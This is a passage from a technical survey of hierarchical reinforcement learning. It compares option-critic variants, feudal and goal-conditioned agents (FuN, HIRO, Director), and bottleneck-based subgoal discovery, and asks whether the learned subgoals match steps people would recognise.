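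The corrected rule's main change is to multiply the manager's update by the running option's termination probability, β, so the manager learns most from states where it is likely to have to choose an option. The standard rule weights every visited state equally, including those where the manager has nothing to decide. If all options stop at every step, β is 1 and the two rules are nearly identical, so the standard rule's error matters more as options get longer.

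Riemer and colleagues tested this by raising the deliberation cost from 0 to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1.0 over 60 million training steps in three maze-like Atari games. At the highest cost, standard option-critic became unstable in all three games, while the corrected version showed little or no instability. They then fixed the cost at 0.3 and compared the two versions in seven games, with eight options and ten runs each. After 25 million steps, the corrected version scored higher in all seven, for example 317.7 against 29.3 in Jamesbond and 128.0 against 0.8 in Tutankham.

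With that same cost of 0.3, the corrected agent's options after 10 million steps lasted an average of 5.5 steps in Jamesbond, 7.9 in Alien, 32.4 in Boxing, 242.2 in Tennis and 1,266.3 in Tutankham. (The paper labels these figures as terminations per step, but that ratio cannot exceed one, so they are read here as steps per termination.) An option that lasts more than a thousand steps is close to doing the whole task alone. The correction made training with long options more stable, but option length still depended on how the cost compared with the rewards in each game. Riemer and colleagues say their subject is how to optimise option-critic, not when options are useful, and their results measure only performance and how long options last.

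Another way to get longer options is to add levels. In *Learning Abstract Options* (Riemer, Liu and Tesauro, 2018), options choose among lower options, and an upper option can stop only when all those below it have stopped. An upper option therefore lasts at least as long as the ones below it, but if those last a single step, it may too. When the 2020 study tried three levels in the Atari games, the extra level did not seem to help within 60 million steps.

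### Updating the options that are not running

Klissarov and Precup's repair addresses the advantage of the option that happens to learn first. After each step, their agent updates every option in proportion to the probability that it could have been in force. If option ō brought the agent to state s′ and the manager chooses option o there with probability μ(o|s′), the weight for o is

$$p(o\mid s',\bar o) = \beta_{\bar o}(s')\,\mu(o\mid s') + (1-\beta_{\bar o}(s'))\,[o=\bar o]$$

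where the bracket is 1 if o is the same option as ō and 0 otherwise. With two options, a termination probability of 0.2 and a manager that chooses evenly, the running option gets a weight of 0.9 and the idle one gets 0.1. If the running option always stops, each gets 0.5. If it never stops, the idle option gets nothing, so the method helps neglected options least when the current one is most persistent.

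In the four rooms, the agent reached option-critic's performance in about half as many episodes, and its options divided the grid more clearly. But updating every option at every step also made the options more alike. Klissarov and Precup therefore added a setting that controls how often the agent updates all options instead of only the running one, and intermediate values kept the options more distinct. In a task where a simulated car must climb a hill, more frequent updates did not make the options more alike.

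Simulated robots were also trained on one task and then switched to a harder one. A four-legged robot first learned to walk forwards and then had to get around walls. In one run, it used one option to move forwards and the other to get around the walls. In a three-dimensional maze, the agent used one option to go to the middle and look for the red goal, and the other to approach the goal once it was in view. A person could easily have named the steps these options carried out.

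These examples show that the method can produce correspondence, but not how often it does. Klissarov and Precup saw meaningful behaviour more often with their method than without it, though some random seeds and learning rates still gave degenerate options. Option durations also varied widely between runs. The options became truly long only after the task changed, so the researchers suggested that facing several tasks may itself encourage useful options. If so, the walls were partly responsible for the readable options.

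### Rewarding predictable endings

Harutyunyan and colleagues took the task's reward out of the termination decision altogether. The options' policies still learn from reward, but each termination function learns to make the option end in as few different states as possible. The measure is the entropy of the final state:

$$H(X_f\mid o) = -\sum_{x} P_o(x)\,\log_2 P_o(x)$$

P_o(x) is the probability that option o ends in state x, averaged over all the states where it starts. An option that always ends in the same state has an entropy of 0, and one that ends in four states equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. Averaging rules out one-step options. A single move to the right has a perfectly predictable result from any one cell, but using it from four different cells of the corridor leads to four different places.

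To apply this, the agent learns a model of where each option is likely to end from each starting state. It then uses the model to raise the termination probability in states where the option usually ends and lower it in states the option passes through. The measure makes sense only for options that eventually stop. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw no options that ran forever in their experiments, but they had no general way of ruling them out.

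They compared the termination critic with the deliberation cost in the four rooms, moving the goal among eight locations every 20 episodes. The manager could see the goal and the options could not. The termination critic learned faster on average across the settings they tried, and its options stopped in small regions, though an option did not always settle on a single region. The options also kept distinct policies, which the researchers credit to the options stopping in different regions, although the changing goals may have helped.

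Predictable endings restore temporal extension and make options easier to describe, because "goes to this corner" is a usable name. They do not ensure correspondence, however. In the corridor, an option that ends when the agent has the key and one that always ends a step later both have an entropy of 0, so the objective does not distinguish between them. In a small test problem, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that learning favoured ending the option in whichever state it visited most, provided its initial termination probability there was not too low. That state could be a doorway, but it could equally be a point in a corridor that every route happens to cross.

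Another experiment compared sets of four options by how much they sped up planning for every possible goal in the grid. Some sets led to the hallways, some to the centres of rooms and some to randomly chosen cells, and the researchers varied how reliably each option stopped at its target. Planning generally improved as the options stopped more reliably. The learned options did about as well as the more reliable random-cell options, so an option can help planning even if it ends somewhere no person would pick out.

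## Goals as learned vectors and goals as observable states

A person can name the termination critic's options only after watching where they end. Alternatively, the manager can specify an outcome and the designer can reward the worker for achieving it, which rules out the free relabelling that the task's reward allows. Whether a person can understand that outcome depends mostly on the goal space. Some researchers let the agent learn a space of abstract vectors, while others use quantities that the agent observes directly, such as positions.

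### The two feudal rules

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* set out two rules for a hierarchy of this kind. The first, reward hiding, also means that a sub-manager gets no reward if it misses its subgoal, even if its actions complete the manager's task. Because the reward depends only on the subgoal, the lower levels can learn to reach their subgoals before the agent has finished the whole task. The second rule, information hiding, gives each level only the detail it needs. A manager observes the environment at the scale of the tasks it sets. The task it has been given is hidden from its sub-managers, and how it carries out that task is hidden from the level above.

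Dayan and Hinton tested these rules in a maze where the agent had to find a goal. They divided the maze into quarters, then kept dividing each quarter until they reached single squares, and assigned a manager to each region. A manager could order a move to the next region north, south, east or west, or a search within the current region. A level updated its value estimates only if the levels below had done what it ordered. A person can read the agent's plan as a chain of directions, from "go to the quarter to the south" down to "step east". The plan is readable because Dayan and Hinton chose the regions and defined what counted as obeying each command.

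In a 32 × 32 maze, the hierarchy at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, because many of its moves did not carry out any order, but it then learned much faster. The same happened after the researchers moved the goal. They did little to tune either method and advise caution about the comparison. The map also caused some mistakes. In a smaller maze with a barrier, for example, the agent went north from one square where south was the better route.

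Information hiding can even make a problem insoluble, as Dayan and Hinton acknowledge. For example, suppose the corridor's manager sees only whether the agent is left or right of the door. An order to move right succeeds if the agent has the key and fails if it doesn't, and the manager cannot tell which case it is in. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a more recent proof that Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy. Each level therefore eventually learns its tasks well, but the tasks may still be ones that no person would recognise.

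### Directions in a learned space

Vezhnevets and colleagues kept feudal reinforcement learning's split between manager and worker but dropped its hand-designed map. In their FeUdal Networks (FuN), a neural network converts what the agent sees into a latent state *s*, a vector that represents the situation for the manager. The manager's goal *g* is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction in which the latent state should move over the next *c* = 10 steps. The researchers chose directions because a worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. Their examples include evading an enemy and swimming up for air.

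The worker's intrinsic reward is

$$r^I_t = \frac{d_{\cos}(s_t - s_{t-1},\, g_{t-1}) + \dots + d_{\cos}(s_t - s_{t-c},\, g_{t-c})}{c}, \qquad d_{\cos}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{|a||b|}$$

The cosine similarity d_cos is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the goal is (1, 0) and the latent state has moved by (3, 4), the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. A move of (0.03, 0.04) also scores 0.6. Because distance does not affect the score, the worker never completes a goal. The manager also issues a new goal at every step, and the worker acts on the sum of the recent ones. The worker's instructions therefore change gradually, and a record of them has no clear boundaries between goals.

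Since every part of the network is differentiable, the researchers could have trained the manager by passing the worker's gradient back through the goal. They blocked this path because it would have made the goals "just internal latent variables", without any semantic meaning. The gradient would have moved each goal towards whatever numbers led the worker to better actions, whether or not those numbers described a direction. Instead, the manager learns from its own rule:

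$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t\,\nabla_\theta\, d_{\cos}\big(s_{t+c}-s_t,\, g_t(\theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the manager's parameters and A is the return minus the manager's estimate of it. The update turns the goal towards the direction the agent travelled over the next *c* steps if the return was higher than estimated, and away from that direction if it was lower. The update treats the latent states as fixed, since otherwise training could improve the match by changing the latent space instead of the goal.

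Vezhnevets and colleagues call this a transition policy gradient, and they derive it by skipping over the worker's individual actions. Each goal leads to some distribution *p* over the states the agent may reach *c* steps later. If the end state counts as the manager's choice, the usual policy gradient is

$$(R_t - V_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(s_{t+c}\mid s_t, g_t)$$

If *p* is proportional to the exponential of d_cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t), its logarithm is d_cos plus a constant that does not depend on θ, which gives the manager's rule. This assumes that the worker tends to move in the direction the manager sets, so the rule relies on faithfulness without measuring it. The researchers expect the assumption to hold reasonably well because the worker's reward encourages it.

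The network's design guarantees that the goal enters the worker's decision. The worker outputs a matrix U with a row of 16 numbers for each action, and its action probabilities are softmax(U*w*), where *w* is a linear function of the recent goals. That function has no constant term, so the worker cannot learn to replace the goals with a fixed vector. But the goal's influence could still be slight. The function might reduce the goals to a single number, positive for nearly everything the manager sends, and multiply a fixed vector by it. The worker would then rank the actions in the same order for nearly every goal, and the goal would only affect how strongly the worker preferred the top-ranked action. The worker receives both an intrinsic reward and the task's reward, and only the intrinsic reward discourages this.

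### What FeUdal Networks learned

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent must pick up a key before it earns any reward, FuN solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A recurrent network of about the same size without a manager took more than 300 million steps to solve that room, which is worth 400 points, and made no further progress until about 900 million.

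To interpret the goals, the researchers found the later state in the episode that lay closest to each goal's direction. Many goals matched the same few frames, including the ladder and the key, which were roughly the places that designers had specified by hand in an earlier system. This is good evidence that the learned goals correspond to observable states, though it comes from one room. Because the method finds a best match for any vector, the evidence is how often different goals match the same frames.

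The researchers came closer to testing faithfulness in Seaquest, the submarine game. They recorded the manager's goals, picked one and gave it to the worker as a constant input for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it swim up for air, a step a player would recognize. But because the researchers interpreted each goal after watching what it did, the test shows only that different goals have different effects. It doesn't show that the worker follows a goal whose meaning is already known.

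FuN scored well above the network without a manager in Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar and Gravitar and about seven times as high in Frostbite, but lower in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. After 200 million steps, FuN matched option-critic's published score in Seaquest, doubled it in Ms. Pac-Man, more than tripled it in Zaxxon and scored more than twenty times as high in Asterix. These results average the five best agents from 100 runs with random settings, so they do not describe a typical run.

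Vezhnevets and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed:

- Letting the worker's gradient train the goals, with no intrinsic reward, lowered scores significantly.
- Training the manager with an ordinary policy gradient, as if its goals were continuous actions, also lowered them significantly.
- So did replacing directions with absolute positions in the latent space.
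- Paying the worker only the intrinsic reward did better than these three changes but worse than the full design.
- Setting the manager's horizon to one step instead of ten hurt less than most of the other changes.

The first change removed both the gradient block and the intrinsic reward, so we can't tell from it which of the two mattered. That experiment also measured scores, not whether the goals kept their meaning, which was the researchers' reason for blocking the gradient. The fourth result involves a trade-off between scoring well and following the manager's goals, because the agent scored best when its worker had a reason to depart from them.

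### Goals the agent can observe

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, did without a learned space. In their system, HIRO, a goal is a desired change in the agent's observed state. Their agent is a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which learns to move by applying torques to its joints. If the position part of a goal is (3, 4), the manager wants the ant to go 3 units along one axis and 4 along the other. The worker's reward is the negative distance from the target:

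$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert_2$$

The manager picks a new goal every *c* steps. In between, a fixed rule subtracts the ant's movement from the goal, so the target stays in the same place. If the ant moves 1 unit along the first axis, the goal (3, 4) becomes (2, 4).

HIRO's goals also cover the ant's height, orientation and joint angles, so a person can picture each goal as a second ant in the target pose. The worker's reward depends on all of these. When the ant is 5 units from the target, a joint error of 0.5 only increases the distance from 5 to 5.02, but when the ant is 0.5 units away, the same error increases it from 0.5 to 0.71. Near the target, a sizeable part of the worker's reward therefore depends on a leg position that may have nothing to do with the task.

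Using observed states as goals also gives the worker a useful reward from the first step of training. In FuN, the worker's reward means little until the latent space becomes meaningful.

HIRO also learns from old experience, which quickly becomes outdated while the worker is still improving. Suppose the manager once asked for a move of +5 and the unskilled worker managed only +2. Once the worker can do +5, the old record is misleading, because it pairs a request for +5 with the results of a move of +2. HIRO therefore replaces the old goal with one that makes the recorded actions most likely under the current worker, which means maximising

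$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i - \mu^{lo}(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert^2$$

where *a* is a recorded action and μ^lo gives the action the current worker would take under the candidate goal. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually took place, and eight random goals near that change. In the example, the new label would probably be close to +2.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks. In Gather, the ant earns a point for each apple and loses one for each bomb. In the other three, it has to walk around a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, or push a block into a chasm and cross on it. FuN's code was not public, so the researchers rebuilt three of its components inside HIRO. The table shows the best average score or success rate within 10 million steps, over ten runs.

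| Version | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| With a learned goal space | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With FuN's cosine reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With a FuN-style manager update | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| With all three | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learned goal space did worst of the three individual changes, but these tasks favour observed states because the observations already include the ant's coordinates and three of the four tasks consist of reaching a location. Vezhnevets and colleagues had tested FuN on screen images, which do not directly give the agent's position.

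The relabelling mattered less than the choice of goal space. Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well and fell clearly behind only in the two tasks with blocks. In Gather, training the worker first and then freezing it worked better than HIRO's method, which the researchers take to mean that their correction is imperfect. A single policy without a manager made almost no progress on any task, but this alone does not show that the meaning of the goals was responsible.

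Hierarchical actor-critic, which Levy, Platt and Saenko proposed in 2017, also has each level set observable states as goals for the level below. It corrects old records by hindsight, treating the state the worker reached as the goal the manager had set. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared this correction with HIRO's in a U-shaped ant maze over five runs. Both sped up learning, and HIRO's did better. In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) credit hierarchical actor-critic with interpretable hierarchies but point out that its goal space must already be meaningful.

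Goals can also be objects, such as the ladder and key in Montezuma's Revenge, which were specified by hand for h-DQN, a system Kulkarni and colleagues published in 2016. As Rafati and Noelle describe it, the designer lists the candidate subgoals, the manager chooses one, and the worker acts until it reaches that subgoal or the episode ends. A person can understand these subgoals immediately, and each one ends when the worker reaches it instead of after a fixed number of steps. But the designer has to know in advance which objects matter, so the agent learns only when to pursue each one.

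### How much a learned goal space can lose

Observed states become impractical as goals when the agent's observations are camera images. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so the manager would have to generate a whole image for every subgoal. The distance reward would also depend mostly on irrelevant details. If the corridor's key covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels, picking it up changes 0.4% of the image, while a shadow across the wall could change far more. The same problem affects the robot whose subgoal for a cup includes every object on the table.

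A learned space can leave out such detail, but its vectors have meaning only relative to the network that encodes the states. Reordering the coordinates of FuN's latent space and its goals in the same way would leave every cosine similarity unchanged, so the third number in a goal vector has no consistent meaning across training runs. To read a goal, a person needs the encoder or examples of what that goal leads to.

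Later in 2018, the team behind HIRO studied what a goal space can leave out without harming performance. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, consider an encoder *f* that turns each state into a vector of *d* numbers. Every *c* steps, the manager chooses a goal from that space and the worker tries to bring *f* of the state close to it. Let Ψ be the rule that turns a state and a goal into the worker's behaviour for the next *c* steps. The cost of working through Ψ is the largest gap in value, over all states, between a manager that can call for any *c*-step behaviour and the best manager limited to these goals:

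$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) = \sup_{s}\left[V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi^*_{hier}}(s)\right]$$

Now suppose that for every starting state and every *c*-step behaviour, some goal makes the worker end up in nearly the same places. The researchers measure "nearly" by the total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions over states are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They average it over the *c* steps with most of the weight on the last. If this average never exceeds ε, then

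$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) \le C\varepsilon, \qquad C = \frac{2\gamma\,R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^c)}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. (The paper writes C with a weighted sum that works out at 1/(1 − γ).)

The proof compares how often the two agents visit each state. If the worker's distribution over states differs only slightly from the ideal manager's target, the differences add up over later decisions, but discounting limits the total. Multiplying that total by the largest reward gives a bound on the gap in value.

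For a discount of 0.99, ten steps per goal and rewards between −1 and 1, C is about 2,071. Policy values can differ by at most 200 in this case, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.1. The manager must therefore be able to reproduce every possible ten-step behaviour quite accurately, including those that no good policy would use.

The bound concerns what the manager can request, not whether a person can understand the request. In the corridor, a goal space that recorded only the key and the door would be easy to read, but the manager could not use it to request the last walk from cell 5 to cell 8, because neither the key nor the door changes on the way. If a goal space instead gave every state an arbitrary code number, and the worker always reached the requested state, the manager could request any state without loss, but nobody could read the goals without the codebook.

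To learn a suitable encoder, Nachum and colleagues train *f* together with a second network, φ, which takes a state and the next *c* actions and predicts a point in the goal space. For each of the next *c* states, the loss is, up to a weight,

$$D\big(f(s_{t+k}),\varphi\big) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\left[e^{-D(f(\tilde s),\varphi)}\right]$$

where D is a distance and s̃ is a state drawn at random from past experience. The first term pulls the prediction towards the states the actions led to, and the second pushes it away from random ones. The encoder therefore keeps the features that the agent's actions can change predictably. The researchers prove that the bound holds if a quantity of this kind is small in the worst case and the worker's reward has a matching extra term. In practice they minimise its average over stored experience, which does not guarantee a good worst case.

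The learned goals were often readable anyway. With two-dimensional goals, the ant's path through the U-shaped corridor had nearly the same shape in the learned space as on a map, even when a 5 × 5 pixel top-down image replaced the ant's coordinates. Two standard ways of compressing states did not recover that shape. Except in the simplest tasks, which used a moving point instead of an ant, the method was the only one to approach the performance of an agent whose goals were the true coordinates. One of the methods that fell short used the whole observation as the goal, so HIRO's success with observed states had depended partly on its designers choosing position readings as goals.

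In another task, the ant had to push a small block through the corridor. The researchers changed either the ant's coordinates or the block's in the agent's observation and checked how far the learned vector moved. It moved much more when they changed the block's coordinates, which mostly determine the reward, though early in the episode it was sensitive to both. This test helps show what a learned goal refers to, but it requires knowing which variables to change.

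### Turning learned goals into pictures

Hafner and colleagues made learned goals easier to inspect with an agent called Director. It learns a world model, a network that compresses observations into a state of 1,024 numbers and predicts how that state will change. A second network compresses these states into codes of eight symbols with eight possible values each, or about 16.8 million possible codes. Every eight steps, the manager picks a code and the second network expands it into a full state vector, which becomes the worker's goal. The world model can turn this vector back into an image, so a person can view the goal.

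The worker earns

$$r_t = \frac{g\cdot s_{t+1}}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert s_{t+1}\rVert)$$

Director's goal reward equals the cosine similarity between the state and goal vectors if they have the same length and is smaller otherwise. A state that points in the goal's direction but is half as long gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. Under the plain cosine, the worker could stay near the origin, where a small move is enough to face any direction. Unlike FuN's worker, Director's standard worker gets no task reward, so it cannot improve its return by ignoring the goal. The manager receives the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

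Director learned to solve four ant mazes using images from the robot's camera and a reward only at the goal. A similar agent without a manager solved only the smallest maze. In another set of tasks, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order, with a reward only for completing the sequence. Director succeeded with three to six pads, but an exploration method without a hierarchy failed completely with six.

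Hafner and colleagues decoded the goals chosen by Director's manager into images. In one maze, the goals showed a purple wall in the middle, then the reward object, and then the brown wall behind it. In Crafter, a survival game, they showed an inventory with more wood and stone, and a cave or small island as night fell. Hafner and colleagues conclude from looking through episodes that Director chooses meaningful goals that suit each task. This evidence is more convincing in Crafter and the first maze, where a person would list similar steps, than in tasks where the images show little more than success. In another, simple maze game, for instance, the goal was the animation that plays whenever the agent collects the reward.

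The images leave out several things:

- A still picture cannot show speed. In a walking task, the goals showed a body leaning forward, and the researchers think it likely that the manager was also asking for high forward velocity, which the underlying vector can contain.
- The image does not indicate which parts of it matter. In Crafter, the manager mostly used the inventory and put less effort into the surroundings, but the decoded picture shows both. Hafner and colleagues suggest goals with masks, which would let the manager specify only the relevant parts.
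- The manager replaces its goal every eight steps but often chooses states much further away. An image may therefore show a distant target that the worker is not supposed to reach before the next goal arrives.
- The decoder produces an image for any vector, including one that corresponds to no state the agent could be in, so a clear picture does not prove that the goal is achievable.

In the ant maze, the manager also used fewer intermediate goals as training went on and the worker could travel further on its own. An agent's plan may therefore become less informative as the agent improves, because the worker handles more of the behaviour. Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use the decoded goals to investigate failures afterwards and, in some situations, to step in while the agent is running. Both uses require the worker to follow the goals faithfully. The simplest check would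 be to set a goal by hand and compare its decoded image with where the agent ends up.

*Forecaster* (2023) kept Director's manager, worker and goal codes but added a model that predicts over longer stretches of time, so the manager can compare several possible futures before choosing a goal.

### Subgoals taken from recordings

In offline learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The 2025 survey by Klissarov and colleagues treats this as a separate setting and lists two families of methods for it, one of which is hindsight subgoal relabelling. Recordings usually contain no subgoals from a manager, so such a method uses a later state from the same recording as the subgoal for the steps that led to it. The worker learns to reproduce those steps, and the manager learns to propose such states.

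A later state in a recording can serve as a subgoal directly, as an observable goal, or after an encoder has compressed it into a learned vector. In both cases, at least one agent reached that state from the earlier one, so the subgoals used in training are achievable, though the manager may still request impossible ones in new situations. Faithfulness is also harder to check, because the worker has practised only the transitions in the data. If every corridor recording runs straight to cell 8, the worker has no examples of returning to cell 0, so its training gives it no basis for following that request.

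Taking subgoals at fixed intervals does not divide the task where a person would. With an interval of five steps, the corridor's first subgoal is "in cell 4, holding the key" and the second is "in cell 8, with the door open". Both are easy to understand, but neither marks the moment when the agent picks up the key or opens the door.

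## Subgoals computed from the structure of the environment

Picking up the key and opening the door stand out in the corridor's transition graph, which has a node for each state and an edge from one state to another if a single action can take the agent there. The graph has 21 nodes, because the agent can be in cells 0 to 5 without the key, in the same six cells with the key while the door is closed, and in all nine cells once the door is open. These groups form three chains. The only link from the first chain to the second is picking up the key in cell 3, and the only link from the second to the third is opening the door in cell 5. An algorithm can look for the bottleneck states at these links without knowing the task's reward.

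### Successful paths and graph cuts

An early method still relied on the task's outcome. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that occur on successful attempts and not on failed ones. Klissarov and colleagues write the score as

$$DD(s)=\prod_{\tau\in T^+}P(s\in\tau)\prod_{\tau\in T^-}\big(1-P(s\in\tau)\big)$$

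where T⁺ and T⁻ are the successful and failed attempts, and P(s∈τ) is the share of attempt τ that the agent spent in state s. Any state that scores above a threshold becomes a subgoal.

The methods are easier to compare in a smaller environment. Suppose two rooms are joined by a door, which is itself a state. Each room has three states, all linked to one another. One of them is also linked to the door, and the other two are farther away, which makes seven states in total.

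The agent starts at the far left, and the goal is at the far right. In one attempt it reaches the goal by visiting five states, in another by visiting six, and in a third it fails after five steps in the left room, one of them beside the door. The door scores 1/5 × 1/6 × 1, or 1/30. The state just before it scores 4/5 of that, because the agent also visited that state in the failed attempt. But the goal and the state just after the door also score 1/30, so the measure separates the two sides of the door but doesn't distinguish the door from the states after it.

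Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, raise two further problems. The agent must succeed at least once, and usually many times, before it has anything to compare, and the method cannot find bottlenecks that are not on the way to the current goal. Stolle and Precup (2002) addressed the second problem by looking for states that recur across many tasks, but their agent first had to solve all those tasks.

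Q-Cut, which Menache, Mannor and Shimkin proposed in 2002, looks for the set of graph edges with the lowest total weight whose removal separates a start state from a goal state. In the seven-state graph, removing one link at the door separates the rooms, while cutting off a single far state means removing two. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2004) cuts a graph built only from the agent's most recent experience, so the agent does not need a map of the whole environment.

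### Counting shortest paths

Şimşek and Barto argue that a doorway is useful because it lies between many starting points and destinations, and that cutting a graph captures this only indirectly. They score each state *v* by the shortest paths that run through it:

$$\sum_{s\neq t\neq v}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\,w_{st}$$

Here σ_st is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through *v*, and w_st is the weight given to that pair of states. With equal weights, the score is betweenness, a standard measure of how central a node is in a network. A state becomes a subgoal if its score is at least as high as those of its immediate neighbours.

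In the seven-state graph, every path between the rooms passes through the door. Counting each pair of states once, the door scores 3 × 3 = 9. The state beside it in either room scores 2 × 4 = 8, from paths between the two far states in that room and the four states on the other side. The far states score 0. With these scores, the door is the only subgoal.

The measure also does well in the corridor. Since the agent cannot undo picking up the key, journeys have to count separately in each direction. The graph then has exactly two local peaks, at cell 3 with the key just picked up (123) and at cell 5 with the door just opened (126). These are the endpoints of *get-key* and *open-door*, the options a person would write. The third option, *reach-goal*, is missing because cell 8 is a dead end that scores 0 and matters only for its reward.

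Unweighted betweenness in effect treats every possible journey as a task. Like Wan and Sutton's score over several goals, it can place a subgoal one cell away from the doorway. Şimşek and Barto report that in a grid of two rooms, the two cells on either side of the doorway score highest. If each room has *n* cells, the doorway scores n². The cell next to it scores (n − 1)(n + 1), or n² − 1, plus every shortest path within its own room that passes through it. In the seven-state graph, no shortest path within a room passes through the cell next to the doorway, so the doorway scores highest.

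Şimşek and Barto computed the measure for several standard test problems:

- In Taxi, where a cab collects and delivers passengers on a 5 × 5 grid, the subgoals included reaching the passenger, reaching the destination with the passenger on board, and two narrow points on the map. They closely resembled the skills that other researchers had written by hand.
- In Playroom, an agent handles a light switch, a music button, a ball, a bell and a toy monkey. The peaks were at states that led to a change in the light, the music or the monkey's mood.
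- In Tic-Tac-Toe, they gave weight only to paths that ended in a win. Ten of the peaks were positions from which the agent could set up a fork, which creates two ways to win on the next turn.

The Taxi and Playroom results are good evidence that the subgoals match common sense in environments with few states, though the researchers judged the match themselves. The Tic-Tac-Toe weights also bring reward back into the calculation.

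They then tested the skills in Playroom and two grid worlds, giving an agent 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals. Agents with betweenness skills needed far fewer steps than agents with only single actions. Skills that led to random states sometimes helped too, but much less.

### Whether people choose the same subgoals

Psychologists have asked people directly. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, first defined the best hierarchy for a set of tasks and then tested whether people use it. Their criterion is the probability that an agent with a given set of options, whose choices are otherwise random, would produce the shortest path for every task:

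$$P(\text{paths}\mid\text{options})=\prod_i\frac{1}{(d_i+m_i)^{r_i}\;d_i^{\,o_i}}$$

Here dᵢ is the number of single actions available at step *i*, and mᵢ is the number of options that can start there. The exponent rᵢ is 1 if the manager makes a new choice at that step, and oᵢ is 1 if a new choice is made inside an option. Each is 0 otherwise.

Taking logarithms turns this into the length of a description in bits. Suppose each state has four actions, and two options can start where a five-step path begins. Without options, describing the path takes 5 × log₂4 = 10 bits. If one of the options covers the path and earlier tasks have already fixed its behaviour, the description needs only the manager's choice among the four actions and two options, or about 2.6 bits. Useless options lengthen descriptions because they add to the manager's list of choices. Solway and colleagues prove that the hierarchy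 with the shortest description also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts an agent needs to find the right behaviour by trial and error. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that the termination critic's preference for predictable endings came partly from this argument.

In a grid of four rooms where every shortest path was a task, the best hierarchy had the doorways as its subgoals. A simulated agent with options for reaching doorways learned much faster than one without options, while an agent with options for reaching corners learned much more slowly. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between pegs, the best hierarchy divided the states into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

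Four experiments tested people:

1. Forty people learned the layout of a virtual town with ten locations. They never saw a map, only which locations were adjacent, and every location had exactly three neighbours. They then chose a site for a bus stop that would help them make deliveries between unknown locations. After an adjustment for chance, they picked the two bottleneck locations first 4.4 times as often as the others.
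2. Ten people made deliveries in a town with two regions and a central bottleneck, with no mention of a bus stop. When they had to list the locations on a shortest route in any order, they tended to start with the bottleneck. They also tended to pick it when they had to name just one location.
3. Twenty-one people judged whether a location lay on the shortest route between two others. They answered correctly sooner when the location was on the boundary between regions.
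4. Thirty-five people solved Tower of Hanoi problems, some of which had two equally short solutions. Seventeen people more often chose the solution that crossed one boundary between regions, and seven more often chose the one that crossed two.

This is the strongest evidence that bottlenecks correspond to the steps people have in mind, because it comes from people's choices and reaction times instead of a researcher's impression of a picture. But the samples were small, and the first three experiments used towns built around an obvious bottleneck, so those three provide little evidence about environments without one.

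The criterion does not always agree with common sense either. In the four rooms, the division it rated best sometimes included an isolated cell near the centre of a room. Solway and colleagues traced this to arbitrary choices between equally short paths, and removed it by picking a more representative set of paths. They suggest that people may find the boundaries by learning to predict what comes next, and don't claim that people calculate anything like this formula.

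*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* later retested this account. It checked every possible division of each graph, whereas Solway and colleagues had used a search that could miss the best one. It then predicted people's choices from the boundary states, those with a neighbour in another region. Its own account is that people weigh how useful a subgoal is against the effort of planning with it.

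### Eigenoptions

Other methods use the shape of the whole graph instead of searching for special states. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. The matrix A has a 1 for each pair of neighbouring states and a 0 elsewhere, and D has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. An eigenvector of L is a list *e* of one number per state for which L*e* = λ*e*. The eigenvalue λ measures how sharply those numbers change between neighbours:

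$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_{\text{edges }(s,s')}\big(e[s]-e[s']\big)^2}{\sum_s e[s]^2}$$

The first eigenvector has the same value everywhere and an eigenvalue of 0. The second changes as gradually as possible, given that its values must add up to zero.

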